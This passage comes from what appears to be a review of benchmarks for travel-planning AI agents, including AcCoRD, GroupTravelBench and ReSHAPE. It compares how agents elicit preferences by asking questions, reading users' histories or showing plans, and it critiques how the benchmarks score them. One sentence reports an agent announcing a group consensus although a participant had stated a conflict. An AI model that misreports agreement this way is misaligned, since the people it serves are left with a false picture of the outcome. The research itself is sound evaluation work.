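| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.56 | 0.44 |
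| GLM-4-32B | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Half the models choose correctly on more than 80% of turns, but planning is the right response on most turns, so an agent that never asked or declined would also do well. The 153 conversations come in four types, with three, three, four and five turns, and an even split between the types would fit the total of 570 turns. Only two of the types call for clarification or refusal. If each conversation of those two types had one turn calling for clarification and one calling for refusal, always planning would be right about 73% of the time, or more often if there were fewer such turns. On this rough estimate, GPT-5.4's score of 0.75 may be no better than planning every time.

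Chen and colleagues examined Gemini-3.1-Pro more closely because it made the best plans overall. They looked at three-message conversations in which the second message is ambiguous or conflicts with something earlier. The model chose the right response to that message 77% of the time. Its accuracy recovered after the traveller cleared up the problem, but request fulfilment on the final turn was only 0.72, so the model didn't always revise the plan correctly even when it had the answer.

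In the five-message conversations, which combine several kinds of change, the ambiguity comes at the third message. Response accuracy there was 0.78 and request fulfilment was 0.41. The accuracy is almost the same as in the short conversations, so the model shows no sign of becoming worse at choosing a response as requirements build up. With about 38 conversations of each type, though, each figure has a margin of error of around 13 percentage points.

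The drop in fulfilment from 0.72 to 0.41 is harder to interpret. The 0.72 comes from the turn after the traveller has resolved the ambiguity, while the 0.41 comes from the ambiguous turn. It is also unclear how a correct clarifying question scores on fulfilment, since asking one doesn't add anything to the plan. The figures therefore don't show that a longer conversation nearly halves the model's ability to use an answer.

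Conversations in which the weather or traffic changes provide better evidence that revising is hard. In these, the agent should produce a new plan without asking questions. Gemini-3.1-Pro responded with a plan 90% of the time, but request fulfilment fell to 0.60, and it kept only 77% of the earlier requirements that still applied.

### Hidden profile, visible profile or past behaviour

*Behavior2Trip* (Cheng, Shan and colleagues, August 2026) has the agent work out preferences from what the traveller has done before, whereas TravelBench hides the profile and Trip+ shows it. The benchmark uses data from a large Chinese travel platform, and each of its 11,400 tasks pairs a short request with an average of about 40 past clicks, favourites and bookings. In one example, a user asks for three days in Beijing without mentioning food or hotels. The history includes bookings at a Hunan restaurant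 and a five-star hotel, so the agent should look for spicy food and luxury hotels without asking.

The histories are tidier than real ones. Gemini 3 Flash generated them by playing users with set preferences, which the researchers had modelled on real logs. Misleading actions appear only as clicks, while every favourite and booking matches the user's preferences, so an agent could in principle ignore the clicks and trust the bookings. In a real history, a booking might also mislead, for example if an employer paid for a five-star hotel on a business trip.

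Even so, on the hardest tasks, GPT-4.1 met every constraint only 0.5% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter model that Cheng, Shan and colleagues trained for the task did so 5.0% of the time. These rates also depend on 22 general checks, including opening hours and meal times, so misread preferences explain only part of the failure.

The researchers also measured how many questions a history can replace. They gave their smaller, 8-billion-parameter model feedback from a simulated user in place of the history. To do as well as it had with the history, the model needed about two rounds of clarification on easy tasks, three on medium and five on hard ones. These tasks involve an average of 1.0, 2.3 and 4.0 kinds of preference, so the history saved roughly one round per kind, plus one. A model trained to ask good questions might need fewer rounds, since this one had learned to work from histories.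 The target was also low on hard tasks, where the model succeeded only about 4% of the time with the history.

| What the agent has | Asking is unnecessary when | Asking is still needed when |
|---|---|---|
| A request only, with the profile hidden | no likely answer would change the result, or a tool can supply the detail | a personal preference would change the choice |
| A visible profile | the profile covers the point and still applies to this trip | the request is ambiguous or conflicts with the profile |
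| Past behaviour | past choices agree with each other and this trip resembles them | the history is thin or mixed, or circumstances have changed |

Even when the user's profile is hidden, an agent doesn't need to ask a driver who wants the nearest charging station any questions, because the answer is the same for everyone with that car in that place.

Giving the agent a traveller's profile removes the need for many questions but raises a few new ones. Suppose a family whose profile lists elderly parents and a relaxed pace asks for a packed day of walking. An agent without the profile would simply plan it, while an agent with the profile can see the conflict and should ask which matters more. A profile also describes habits, which may not hold for a particular trip. Trip+ allows for this with budgets, treating the profile's range as a hard limit only if the traveller states one.

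Agents don't always follow the preferences they are given. The best score for soft preferences in Trip+ was 0.66, even though the agents had the traveller's profile. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 0.39 on comfort and pace, and 99% of its valid plans had some problem with pace, such as too little rest. The scoring rules may explain part of this. For a "relaxed" traveller, three attractions a day earn full marks and five earn none, but the agent isn't told these thresholds. A human travel agent might ask what the traveller means by "relaxed", but Trip+ would count that question as an error.

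When an agent can see a traveller's past behaviour, the value of a question depends on how confident the agent can be without asking. Suppose the made-up Chicago request leaves only cuisine open. Asking adds 0.86 to the chance of a good plan if the agent would otherwise guess blindly, but only 0.10 if the history makes its guess right nine times in ten. With a penalty of 0.2 per question, the agent with the history should plan without asking. History is less useful for party size, because forty bookings for one person are little evidence about a trip on which the traveller is bringing three children.

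## AcCoRD and GroupTravelBench: preferences that bend, form late or conflict

Most of the benchmarks so far give the agent one traveller with a fixed list of wishes. Trip+ lets the traveller add and cancel requirements, but only on a schedule written in advance. Real wishes often depend on what is available. A traveller might accept a queen bed once the king rooms have sold out, or start to care about in-flight meals only after learning that one flight serves them. People who travel together may also want opposite things.

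*AcCoRD*, released in August 2026, adapts UserBench's trips so that some preferences change or appear as the agent reports what it has found. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts two to six travellers, each with a private list of wishes, in one group chat.

### Four kinds of preference

The travel half of *ACCORD* has 100 trips, each with two to four bookings and an average of 11 preferences. (The other half covers shopping in a simulated shop with over a million products.) The preferences come in four kinds.

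| Kind | The traveller's position | What brings it out | Score if the booking misses it | Average per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | needs it but hasn't said so | a direct question | 0 | 5.0 |
| Soft | wants it but could do without | a direct question; the flexibility comes out only when the agent reports difficulty | 0.3 to 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Unachievable | wants something no option offers, and has a fallback | a direct question; the fallback comes out only when the agent reports that the first wish is impossible | 0, if the booking misses the fallback too | 2.3 |
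| Triggered | hasn't thought about it yet | the agent mentions the specific fact | 0 | 1.8 |

The researchers made a random selection of UserBench's own preferences soft and treated the rest as hard. A language model then wrote the unachievable and triggered preferences to fit the available options. Each booking has about 14 options, and only one satisfies every preference once the fallbacks replace the unachievable ones. GPT-5.1 plays the traveller. A second model call checks each of the traveller's replies against the traveller's instructions and requests a new one if it breaks them. A program scores the bookings, so the travel half needs no model judge.

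### A flight and a hotel

In the sample trip, the traveller asks for a one-way flight from New York to San Francisco on 15 December and a hotel there until the 20th. The request leaves out six preferences.

| Booking | Preference | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | direct only | hard |
| Flight | business-class upgrade under $150, or $200 if that is impossible | unachievable |
| Flight | not United, Alaska or American | triggered |
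| Hotel | king-size room; satisfaction falls to 7 out of 10 without it | soft |
| Hotel | washer and dryer | hard |
| Hotel | under $300 a night, or under $400 if that is impossible | unachievable |

The agent can learn about direct flights and the washer and dryer by asking, but the upgrade takes more steps. When the agent asks about it, the traveller gives the first limit, $150. The agent then searches and finds that every suitable upgrade costs more. The traveller agrees to $200 only after the agent reports this. An agent that doesn't report it has to guess what the traveller would accept instead.

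The airline rule is harder to uncover. If the agent asks "Do you have a preferred airline?", the simulated traveller deflects, because its instructions say to reveal the rule only when the agent mentions the specific fact. A message such as "There is a direct United flight at 9 a.m." should work. The reasoning is that people can't report a wish they haven't formed. Someone who has never thought about in-flight meals will sincerely answer "no" to "Anything else?" but may want a meal after learning that one flight includes it. To find such a wish, the agent has to search for options and describe them before booking.

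The airline rule is a weak example of a preference that forms late, though. Most people who refuse to fly with three particular airlines know this beforehand and would say so if asked. Here a sensible question fails because of the simulator's instructions, not because the agent was wrong to ask it.

To get the outcome score, the program averages the preference scores within each booking, then averages the booking scores. Suppose the agent books a direct United flight with a $180 upgrade, and a queen room with a washer and dryer at $350 a night. The flight scores 1 for being direct, 1 for meeting the fallback on the upgrade and 0 for the airline, an average of 0.67. The hotel scores 0.7 for the room and 1 for each of the other two preferences, an average of 0.9. The outcome score is 0.78.

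The task score is the same figure, except that an unfinished trip counts as 0. The perfect-outcome score is 0 here because the trip did not get full marks on every preference.

### The planted distractor

An agent that never negotiates could still pick the right flight by luck. To prevent this, the researchers add a distractor for each unachievable preference. The distractor is an option that satisfies all the other preferences but fails the fallback. Three made-up flights show how it works.

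| Flight | Direct | Airline | Upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the right one) | yes | Delta | $180 |
| B (the distractor) | yes | Delta | $230 |
| C | yes | United | $240 |

An agent that has learned about the airlines can rule out C. A and B both exceed the original $150 limit, and only the $200 fallback distinguishes them. Without a distractor like B, the agent could find A by elimination and never mention the upgrade problem.

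The researchers slightly overstate their case when they say that an agent that doesn't know the fallback cannot identify the right option by chance. A random choice between A and B succeeds half the time, and an agent that knows the traveller hoped to pay under $150 would sensibly take the cheaper upgrade. The distractor works better when the fallback is not a matter of degree, for instance when a traveller who can't have a sea view would settle for a balcony but not for a pool.

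### Results for the five models

All five models date from 2025 or earlier. The table shows their results with the standard ReAct prompt.

| Model | Travel: finished | Travel: outcome | Travel: task | Travel: perfect | Shopping: task | Shopping: perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0.810 | 0.810 | 21.0% | 0.711 | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 0.802 | 0.802 | 13.0% | 0.640 | 20.0% |
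| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 0.664 | 0.650 | 6.0% | 0.665 | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.0% | 0.692 | 0.630 | 6.0% | 0.619 | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.7% | 0.609 | 0.583 | 4.3% | 0.464 | 17.0% |

Claude did best in both the travel and shopping halves, but it satisfied every preference on only about one trip in five. Its highest rate was 29.1%, in shopping with a different prompt. DeepSeek's average travel score was close to Claude's, but it satisfied every preference on far fewer trips.

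The next table gives the travel scores by kind of preference.

| Model | Hard | Soft | Unachievable | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.884 | 0.928 | 0.614 | 0.651 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.868 | 0.949 | 0.575 | 0.657 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.679 | 0.804 | 0.491 | 0.486 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.723 | 0.778 | 0.421 | 0.423 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.659 | 0.776 | 0.460 | 0.382 |

The researchers conclude that models handle hard and soft preferences well, and that triggered preferences are the hardest for every model. The difficulty of triggered preferences is clear in shopping, where models scored between 0.09 and 0.23 on them and no model averaged below 0.6 on any other kind. But in travel, three of the five models scored slightly lower on unachievable preferences than on triggered ones.

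The soft scores look high partly because a missed soft preference still earns credit. If a miss earns 0.5 on average, Claude's score of 0.928 means that Claude satisfied about 86% of soft preferences, no more than the share of hard preferences it satisfied.

The low scores for unachievable preferences in travel may also be partly due to how the researchers built the options. They chose each fallback so that the right option meets it and the competing options don't. A wrong flight can easily be direct, but it will almost always fail the fallback. The score for unachievable preferences is therefore close to the share of bookings where the agent chose the right option, for whatever reason. Claude's figures are consistent with this. If it picks the right option 61% of the time and a trip has three bookings, it would get all three right on about 23% of trips, and its actual rate was 21%. So these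 scores are weak evidence of how well the agents negotiated.

The same reasoning may explain why triggered preferences scored much higher in travel than in shopping. With 14 options, an agent that picks the right flight because it is direct and affordable also satisfies the traveller's unspoken wish about meals. An agent is much less likely to satisfy a niche wish by accident in a shop with a million products.

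The simulated traveller causes some of the failures. When the researchers tested the travel half of the benchmark, GPT-5.1, playing the traveller, revealed a triggered preference in only 75% of the cases where the agent had mentioned the right fact. An agent can therefore do what the benchmark requires and still not learn the preference.

### UncReAct: deciding at each step whether to ask

The researchers also tried a prompt called UncReAct, which makes the agent decide explicitly between asking and acting. At each step, the agent considers whether it is unsure about any preference that matters to the current decision. If it is, it declares "friction" and must message the traveller rather than search. If not, it declares "no friction" and must search or book without messaging the traveller.

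| Model | Trips finished: ReAct | Trips finished: UncReAct | Task score: ReAct | Task score: UncReAct | Messages: ReAct | Messages: UncReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 99.0% | 0.810 | 0.816 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 57.0% | 0.802 | 0.440 | 4.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 91.0% | 0.650 | 0.633 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.0% | 96.0% | 0.630 | 0.651 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
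| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.7% | 22.5% | 0.583 | 0.078 | 3.7 | 7.2 |

These results are for the travel tasks, and the message counts are averages over finished trips. UncReAct greatly lowered the scores of Llama and DeepSeek, which asked so many questions that they often used up their 20 dialogue turns before booking everything. It made little difference to the other three models' scores.

The researchers conclude that a prompt alone can't produce the questioning these tasks need, and that agents will need training. They reason partly from the finding that UncReAct generally didn't change how often the models wrote to the user. Their travel figures contradict that finding, since Claude sent 67% more messages with UncReAct. However, its scores for hard, unachievable and triggered preferences hardly changed, so the extra questions didn't improve its bookings.

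The rule may be part of the problem. An agent that has asked about layovers, price and airline may treat the traveller's preferences as settled. It then declares no friction, which forbids it to describe the flight it has found, so it books the flight. But describing the flight is how it would have brought out a preference the traveller hadn't formed yet. A prompt that also let the agent present an option when it declared no friction would be a fairer test of whether prompting can help.

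### One agent and a chat full of travellers

Cheng and colleagues, who also built TravelBench, released GroupTravelBench in May 2026. They generated its 650 group trips within China from anonymised user profiles, real places and real fares. The groups average 4.2 members and fall into 22 types, such as a couple, a college dormitory or a family with grandparents. Trips last two to seven days and cover one to three cities.

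Each traveller with independent wishes, which excludes toddlers, has a private table of about 23 preferences on average, covering budget, transport, hotels, pace, attractions and food. Members of close groups mostly agree on budget and transport but differ over what to see and eat. Cheng and colleagues reason that people who disagree on the basics would not travel together.

Each simulated traveller opens with a message that reveals one to three preferences. After that, travellers are supposed to reply only when the agent addresses them by name, and to answer only the question it asked. The agent may address one person per message and is instructed to ask about no more than three details at a time. It also has to judge from the wording how much each wish matters, for example by treating "I must take a flight" as a firm requirement but not "If possible, I would prefer to fly".

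Travellers also speak up without being asked when someone proposes something they firmly refuse or that conflicts with something they insist on. An agent can therefore discover some strong preferences by making a proposal and waiting for objections, but it won't discover milder ones this way. A grandmother who would rather avoid spicy food but could put up with it says nothing unless the agent asks her. Nobody can object to the final plan, because submitting it ends the conversation.

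### Utility and fairness

For each traveller, a plan gains 2 points for each thing it includes that they insisted on and 1 for each thing they preferred. It loses 2 points for each thing it includes that they refused, 1 for each thing they hoped to avoid, and 2 for exceeding their budget or pace limits. It loses no points for leaving out something they wanted, even if they insisted on it.

If travellers can't agree, the agent may split the group for part of a day, though everyone shares the hotel and the transport between cities. Splitting into *K* parties costs *K* − 1 points. For *N* travellers with individual scores *u*₁ to *u*_N, the group's utility is

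*GU* = [(*u*₁ + … + *u*_N) − total split penalty] / *N*,

and its fairness compares the worst-off traveller with the best-off:

*GF* = 100 × min(*u*ᵢ) / max(*u*ᵢ).

Suppose Ana insists on visiting a temple and Ben refuses to go. The rest of their plan gives each of them 6 points.

| What the agent does | Ana | Ben | Utility | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both to the temple | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 50 |
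| Skips the temple | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| Gets Ana to give it up | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| Gets Ben to drop his objection | 8 | 6 | 7.0 | 75 |
| Sends Ana alone | 8 | 6 | 6.5 | 75 |

When a traveller agrees to a compromise, the benchmark changes that traveller's table and scores the plan against the new version. Getting Ben to agree therefore gains a point of utility. Getting Ana to agree gains nothing over simply skipping the temple, because the plan loses no points for ignoring her. A real Ana would probably care a good deal whether anyone had asked. (A separate model judge gives marks for how the agent handled the conflict, but utility and fairness leave this out.)

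The fairness measure can also rise when nobody benefits. Skipping the temple instead of sending Ana there alone leaves her worse off and Ben no better off, yet it raises fairness from 75 to 100. A high fairness score can mean that everybody did well or that everybody missed out, so it only makes sense alongside utility.

### How much the agents found out

The table shows results for nine models. "Preferences found" is the share of the travellers' preferences that the agent had correctly recorded by the end, after any compromises.

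| Model | Preferences found | Utility | Fairness | Valid plans | Rounds used | Compromises per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64% | 10.47 | 54.2 | 8% | 7.3 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 7.21 | 48.1 | 1% | 8.9 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 31% | 9.66 | 52.1 | 7% | 2.2 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30% | 8.63 | 44.9 | 12% | 4.3 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 26% | 7.35 | 49.0 | 3% | 3.3 | 0.30 |
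| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 22% | 5.72 | 47.6 | 0% | 2.3 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 21% | 6.97 | 41.9 | 1% | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 18% | 6.20 | 48.6 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct | 18% | 6.12 | 41.7 | 1% | 4.2 | 0.15 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro found about twice as many preferences as any other model. The others learned less than a third of the preferences, even counting those the travellers volunteered in their opening messages. The round limit wasn't the obstacle, since agents could use 15 to 25 rounds depending on difficulty and none averaged more than nine.

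Cheng and colleagues take DeepSeek's lead as confirmation that asking is crucial, but the comparison with Qwen3.6-Max makes this less certain. Qwen found half as many preferences in under a third of the rounds, yet its utility was only 0.8 points lower. This may be partly because the model that wrote the preferences was told to favour each city's most popular attractions, so an agent that plans the famous sights will please many travellers without asking. Utility also rises with the number of tool searches, with a correlation of about 0.85 across models, and DeepSeek and Qwen both searched far more than GPT-5.1 did.

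More conversation helped fairness even less. GPT-5.1 used the most rounds of any model and scored 48.1, slightly below the 48.6 of Qwen3-30B, which barely spoke to the travellers.

At most 12% of the plans met all nine validity rules, mainly because the agents left out journeys within a city. DeepSeek-V4-Pro omitted about 22 of these per plan. A traveller could fix many such gaps by taking a taxi, so a plan that broke the rules could still be useful.

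### Who goes unasked

As groups grow, agents find a smaller share of each member's preferences. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 76% of preferences in pairs and 57% in groups of six, while the other models fell to around 25%. Fairness dropped from about 75 to about 35. DeepSeek still found more than twice as many preferences in total in groups of six as in pairs, so it didn't simply stop asking.

These averages don't show which travellers the agent neglected. An agent that finds 57% of a group's preferences may have found just over half of each of the six travellers' preferences. Or it may have found all the preferences of three travellers and only 14% of the others', which is not much more than their opening messages would reveal. The second agent would probably produce a much less fair plan. Cheng and colleagues don't break down the results by traveller, though they could, because the benchmark stores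 each person's true preferences and the agent's record of them. A breakdown could show, for example, whether agents overlook grandparents more often than parents, or whether they tend to overlook travellers whose opening messages were mild.

Evidence that agents leave people out comes from a simpler task. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could schedule meetings for several simulated people who each knew only their own availability. Llama-3-70B often fixed a time before asking someone whose availability it did not know, and in one case it announced a consensus although a participant had stated a conflict. Newer models do better but still fail often. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 80.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 69.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 68.5%. GLM-5.3's rate was 85.2% when participants disclosed everything and 75.0% when they disclosed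 only part, so part of the difficulty is finding out what is missing. Agents also succeeded less often with larger groups.

On a group trip the gaps are harder to notice, because a missing availability is more obvious than an unspoken dislike of some food.

### Settling conflicts

Agents rarely negotiated. Averaged over four models, 67% of group trips had no successful compromise and only 2% had two or more. Cheng and colleagues conclude that most models plan around a conflict instead of discussing it, or never learn enough to notice one.

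Both explanations are plausible, but the 67% figure makes the problem look worse than it is. Only 33% of the trips contain a direct conflict over an attraction and 21% contain one over food, so at least 46% have neither, and many of those may have had little to negotiate. Some travellers also have instructions to refuse, and no traveller is allowed to agree to more than two compromises. The scoring also gives an agent no reason to talk Ana out of the temple. A better test would count compromises only on trips where one would have improved the plan.

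A compromise can also leave someone unhappy. In *AI Tour Meeting*, Kikuta (2026) removed the central agent and had three simulated travellers propose itineraries to one another and vote on them. A model judge then rated each traveller's satisfaction from 1 to 10.

| Preferences | Turns | Meetings reaching consensus | Average satisfaction | Travellers rated 4 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 10.3 | 100% | 8.93 | 0.7% |
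| Mixed | 12.1 | 100% | 8.39 | 1.3% |
| Conflicting | 25.9 | 94% | 7.13 | 11.3% |

Each row covers 150 travellers, so the last column represents 1, 2 and 17 people. Nearly all the meetings with conflicting preferences still ended in agreement. In one, the other two travellers repeatedly rejected Elena's proposals, and one of them, Jisoo, then urged her to wrap up. Elena accepted an itinerary that the judge rated 3 out of 10 for her. In another, Leila noticed that the group had twice rejected Noah's ideas and proposed a route that included what he wanted.

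Kikuta's software offers two voting rules that treat someone like Elena differently. Under "most pleasure", a new itinerary replaces the current one if the travellers' total score is at least as high. Under "least misery", it does so if the lowest individual score is at least as high. Suppose the current plan scores 6, 6 and 6 and a new one scores 9, 9 and 3. The new plan wins under most pleasure, by 21 points to 18, but loses under least misery because its lowest score is 3 rather than 6. Making the happiest traveller worse off can improve a plan's fairness ratio, but it doesn't help the plan under least misery. The meetings in the table instead used a majority vote that excluded the proposer, so the other two travellers could turn down everything Elena proposed.

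When preferences differed, the group also accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than those from the first. Later speakers could often use the discussion so far to work out what the others wanted. The first speaker had no earlier discussion to draw on, and most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after asking the others what they wanted.

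## ReSHAPE: asking questions compared with showing plans

A question helps only if the traveller knows the answer. In *ACCORD*, some preferences form only after the agent mentions a particular fact. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that travellers often can't say in advance which compromises they would accept, so an agent should show them plans and learn from their reactions.

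In ReSHAPE's main example, a traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8. The traveller would gladly eat at lower-rated places that cost less than half as much, but can't say how much lower the rating could go, because that depends on the restaurants available. The request is complete, but its rating condition is stricter than the traveller means, so a planner that treats 3.8 as a hard constraint will never find the cheaper restaurants.

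ReSHAPE, released in November 2026 by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Washington, compares agents that only ask questions with agents that only show plans, using the same model and simulated traveller for both.

### Trade-offs in decision analysis and recommenders

Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book on decision analysis, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, describes a systematic way to work out how a person weighs one goal against another. The person answers a long list of questions, such as whether a 30-square-metre flat an hour from the centre is better than a 20-square-metre flat five minutes away. The answers give a precise model of what the person wants.

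In *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011, first published in 2006), Viappiani, Faltings and Pu object that these questions are tiring and that people answer them inconsistently. They prefer example-critiquing, in which a program shows real options and the user says what is wrong with them.

Suppose a student wants unfurnished housing near the university and doesn't care whether it is a room, a studio or an apartment. If the program asks about the type, the student may say "apartment" because apartments are usually unfurnished. The program then passes over an unfurnished studio five minutes from campus, which would have suited the student best. If the program shows a furnished room instead of asking, the student can object to the furniture.

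Viappiani and colleagues tested two versions of such a program on 40 people, mostly undergraduates. One version showed the six best matches. The other showed three matches and three suggestions, each chosen because it would become the best option if the user had another, unstated preference. Among participants who started without suggestions, 45% found the housing that they still preferred after they had reviewed the full list. This rose to 80% when they then used the version with suggestions. Among those who started with suggestions, 72% found the housing they preferred, and 67% did when they then searched without suggestions.

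That experiment shows that well-chosen examples help, but not that they work better than questions, because neither version asked any. Viappiani and colleagues expect questioning to work better for important decisions by people who know their preferences well. They also describe ExpertClerk, a sales program that asked questions to narrow the choice and then proposed three contrasting products. Doing both was more efficient than asking or proposing alone.

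Early travel software used the same ideas. The flight planner ATA showed the three best matches along with extreme options, such as the first and last flights of the day. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (2013) uses the example of a vacation-planning assistant to criticise systems that need a traveller's complete preferences before offering any solution.

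### Scoring the specification instead of the plan

Most of the earlier benchmarks score the final plan or booking, which depends on both the planner and what the agent learned. In ReSHAPE, the agent talks to the traveller and revises the specification, and a separate planner then searches for a plan that meets it.

The destination, dates and party size are fixed, and every complete plan that respects them is legal. The initial specification, *C*₀, lists the other conditions in the request. A specification's search space is the set of plans that meet it.

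A hidden utility function, *U*, gives each legal plan a score for how well it suits the traveller. The simulated traveller compares each plan with *p*₀, the best plan the initial specification allows, and accepts anything that scores no more than 0.05 below it. The threshold is therefore

*τ* = *U*(*p*₀) − 0.05.

Only legal plans that score at least *τ* and meet one deal-breaker, a condition that no advantage can outweigh, are acceptable. The request states this condition, but the agent isn't told that it is the deal-breaker.

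An agent can add, remove, loosen or tighten conditions. It can also write a trade-off in the form

*c*ᵢ or (*c*ᵢ⁻ and *c*ⱼ),

where *c*ᵢ is the original condition, *c*ᵢ⁻ is a looser version of it, and *c*ⱼ is a condition on something else that makes up for the loss. For example, restaurants must have a rating of at least 3.8, or at least 3.3 if meals average under $30.

A good specification admits most of the acceptable plans and few others. Recall is the share of the acceptable plans that it admits, and precision is the share of the admitted plans that are acceptable. Both measures weight each plan by its distance from the threshold, |*U*(*p*) − *τ*|, so a plan the traveller would love counts for more than one they would barely accept. F1 combines the two:

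F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It is high only when both are high. All three measures run from 0 to 100 here.

This scoring includes plans the traveller never saw. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took the idea from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), in which Li, Tamkin and colleagues recruited 388 people to try several ways of conveying their preferences, such as answering GPT-4's questions or judging examples it made up. GPT-4 then predicted their decisions on new cases. Its predictions were often more accurate with the interactive methods than with instructions the participants wrote themselves.

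### From Newark to Savannah

One ReSHAPE request is for a three-day trip for two from Newark to Savannah on 3–5 March 2022. The initial specification has three conditions: restaurants that list at most two cuisines on average, lodging rated at least 3.0 (the deal-breaker), and a total cost of at most $1,400.

Only three of the 23 restaurants list two cuisines or fewer, so every plan that meets the specification uses those three. Meal prices are for both travellers.

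| Plan | Restaurants | Cost of the three meals | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any plan under the initial specification | New Raj Kachori Bhandar ($24), Country's Barbecue ($118), Chutneez ($104) | $246 | 3.4 |
| A plan with more cuisines | New Raj Kachori Bhandar ($24), The Mad Teapot ($46), Manohar Dairy ($46) | $116 | 4.1 |

This traveller cares a great deal about the cost of meals and little about the number of cuisines, although the request mentions only the cuisines. The second plan, which includes driving both ways and a room rated 5.0, costs $1,381 in total. Its utility is 0.40, compared with 0.19 for the best plan under the initial specification. The acceptance threshold is 0.14.

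The utility function adds up weighted gains and losses. In this traveller's restaurant score, meal cost has a weight of 1/2 and the number of cuisines has a weight of 1/6. Suppose a restaurant is cheaper than 90% of the alternatives but lists more cuisines than 85% of them. Given what this traveller expects, it scores +4 on cost and −1 on cuisines. Together, these contribute 4 × 1/2 − 1 × 1/6, or about 1.8, to the restaurant's score.

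The trip has 7,402,780 legal plans, of which 51,915 are acceptable. The initial specification allows 20 plans, only seven of them acceptable. The reference specification adds one trade-off, allowing at most two cuisines, or at most six if meals average no more than $56. The table compares these specifications with those Gemini 3.6 Flash produced under four sets of rules, called protocols.

| Specification | Plans admitted | Share acceptable | Precision | Recall | F1 | Planner's result |
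|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 20 | 35% | 58.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | no plan found |
| Reference | 2,680 | 81% | 94.6 | 6.8 | 12.8 | accepted |
| After asking questions | 20 | 35% | 58.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | rejected |
| After checking plans alone | 6,560 | 25% | 19.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | accepted |
| After showing single plans | 47,420 | 41% | 32.9 | 45.6 | 38.2 | accepted |
| After showing pairs of plans | 14,420 | 54% | 56.2 | 18.0 | 27.3 | accepted |

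The agent that could only ask questions asked all ten of its questions but changed nothing. When it asked about the number of cuisines, the traveller replied, "I generally prefer places with a lower variety of cuisines." The answer was true, but it made a minor preference look like a reason to keep the limit.

The agent that showed single plans learned more. The traveller accepted a $1,396 plan whose restaurants listed three cuisines on average, so the agent raised its cuisine limit to three. It later raised the limit to four and the budget to $1,538. The planner then found a $1,514 plan, which the traveller accepted despite the 8% overspend.

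That agent never wrote a trade-off, but it loosened two limits and scored a much higher F1 than the reference specification. The reference is therefore a good revision but not the best possible one, and an agent can do well without finding the trade-off the researchers had in mind.

### How the researchers plant a trade-off

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues started with the 102 TravelPlanner requests used in Collaborative Gym and kept 88. TravelPlanner records few features of each option, so they added eight, including a flight's on-time rate and the number of cuisines a restaurant lists.

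For each request, a program looks for a trade-off that the available options offer. This might mean paying more for something better, accepting something worse to save money, or giving up one quality for another. The program then builds a traveller with six preferences who cares little about what they would lose and a lot about what they would gain. The request includes a limit on what they would lose but leaves out what they would gain.

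The program keeps the case only if the trade-off leads to a plan at least 0.05 better than anything the request allows. The reference specification must also beat simpler changes, such as raising the budget or deleting a condition. When a travel case failed these checks, the researchers could adjust it, for example by changing the budget or the prices.

Every remaining request therefore excludes something the traveller would prefer. This makes the cases useful for comparing agents, but not for estimating how often real requests have this problem.

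The agent has ten units of feedback. Each question it asks or plan it shows uses one unit. Searching the options and checking plans against the specification uses none. The hidden utility function determines whether the traveller accepts a plan, and Claude Haiku 4.5 puts the reply into words. A reply can mention at most one good or bad feature and never contains a number.

### What one trade-off is worth

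The main planner, Gemini 3.6 Flash, produced an acceptable plan for 12% of trips under the initial specification and 55% under the reference specification. With no conditions, it did so for 8%, because acceptable plans make up 0.06% of the legal plans for a typical trip.

Part of the improvement came from making plans easier to find. Under the initial specification, the planner delivered a plan for 66% of trips, and the traveller accepted fewer than one in five of those plans. Under the reference specification, it delivered a plan for 94% of trips, and the traveller accepted nearly three in five.

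ReSHAPE also tested 14 agent systems, built from six language models and four programs for running agents. These agents could choose to ask questions, show plans or work alone. The table shows a selection, with a second planner, GPT-6 Luna, for comparison.

| Source of the specification | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accepted: Gemini planner | Accepted: GPT-6 Luna planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
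| Initial request | 12.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 12% | 14% |
| Reference trade-off | 26.5 | 53.8 | 21.5 | 55% | 47% |
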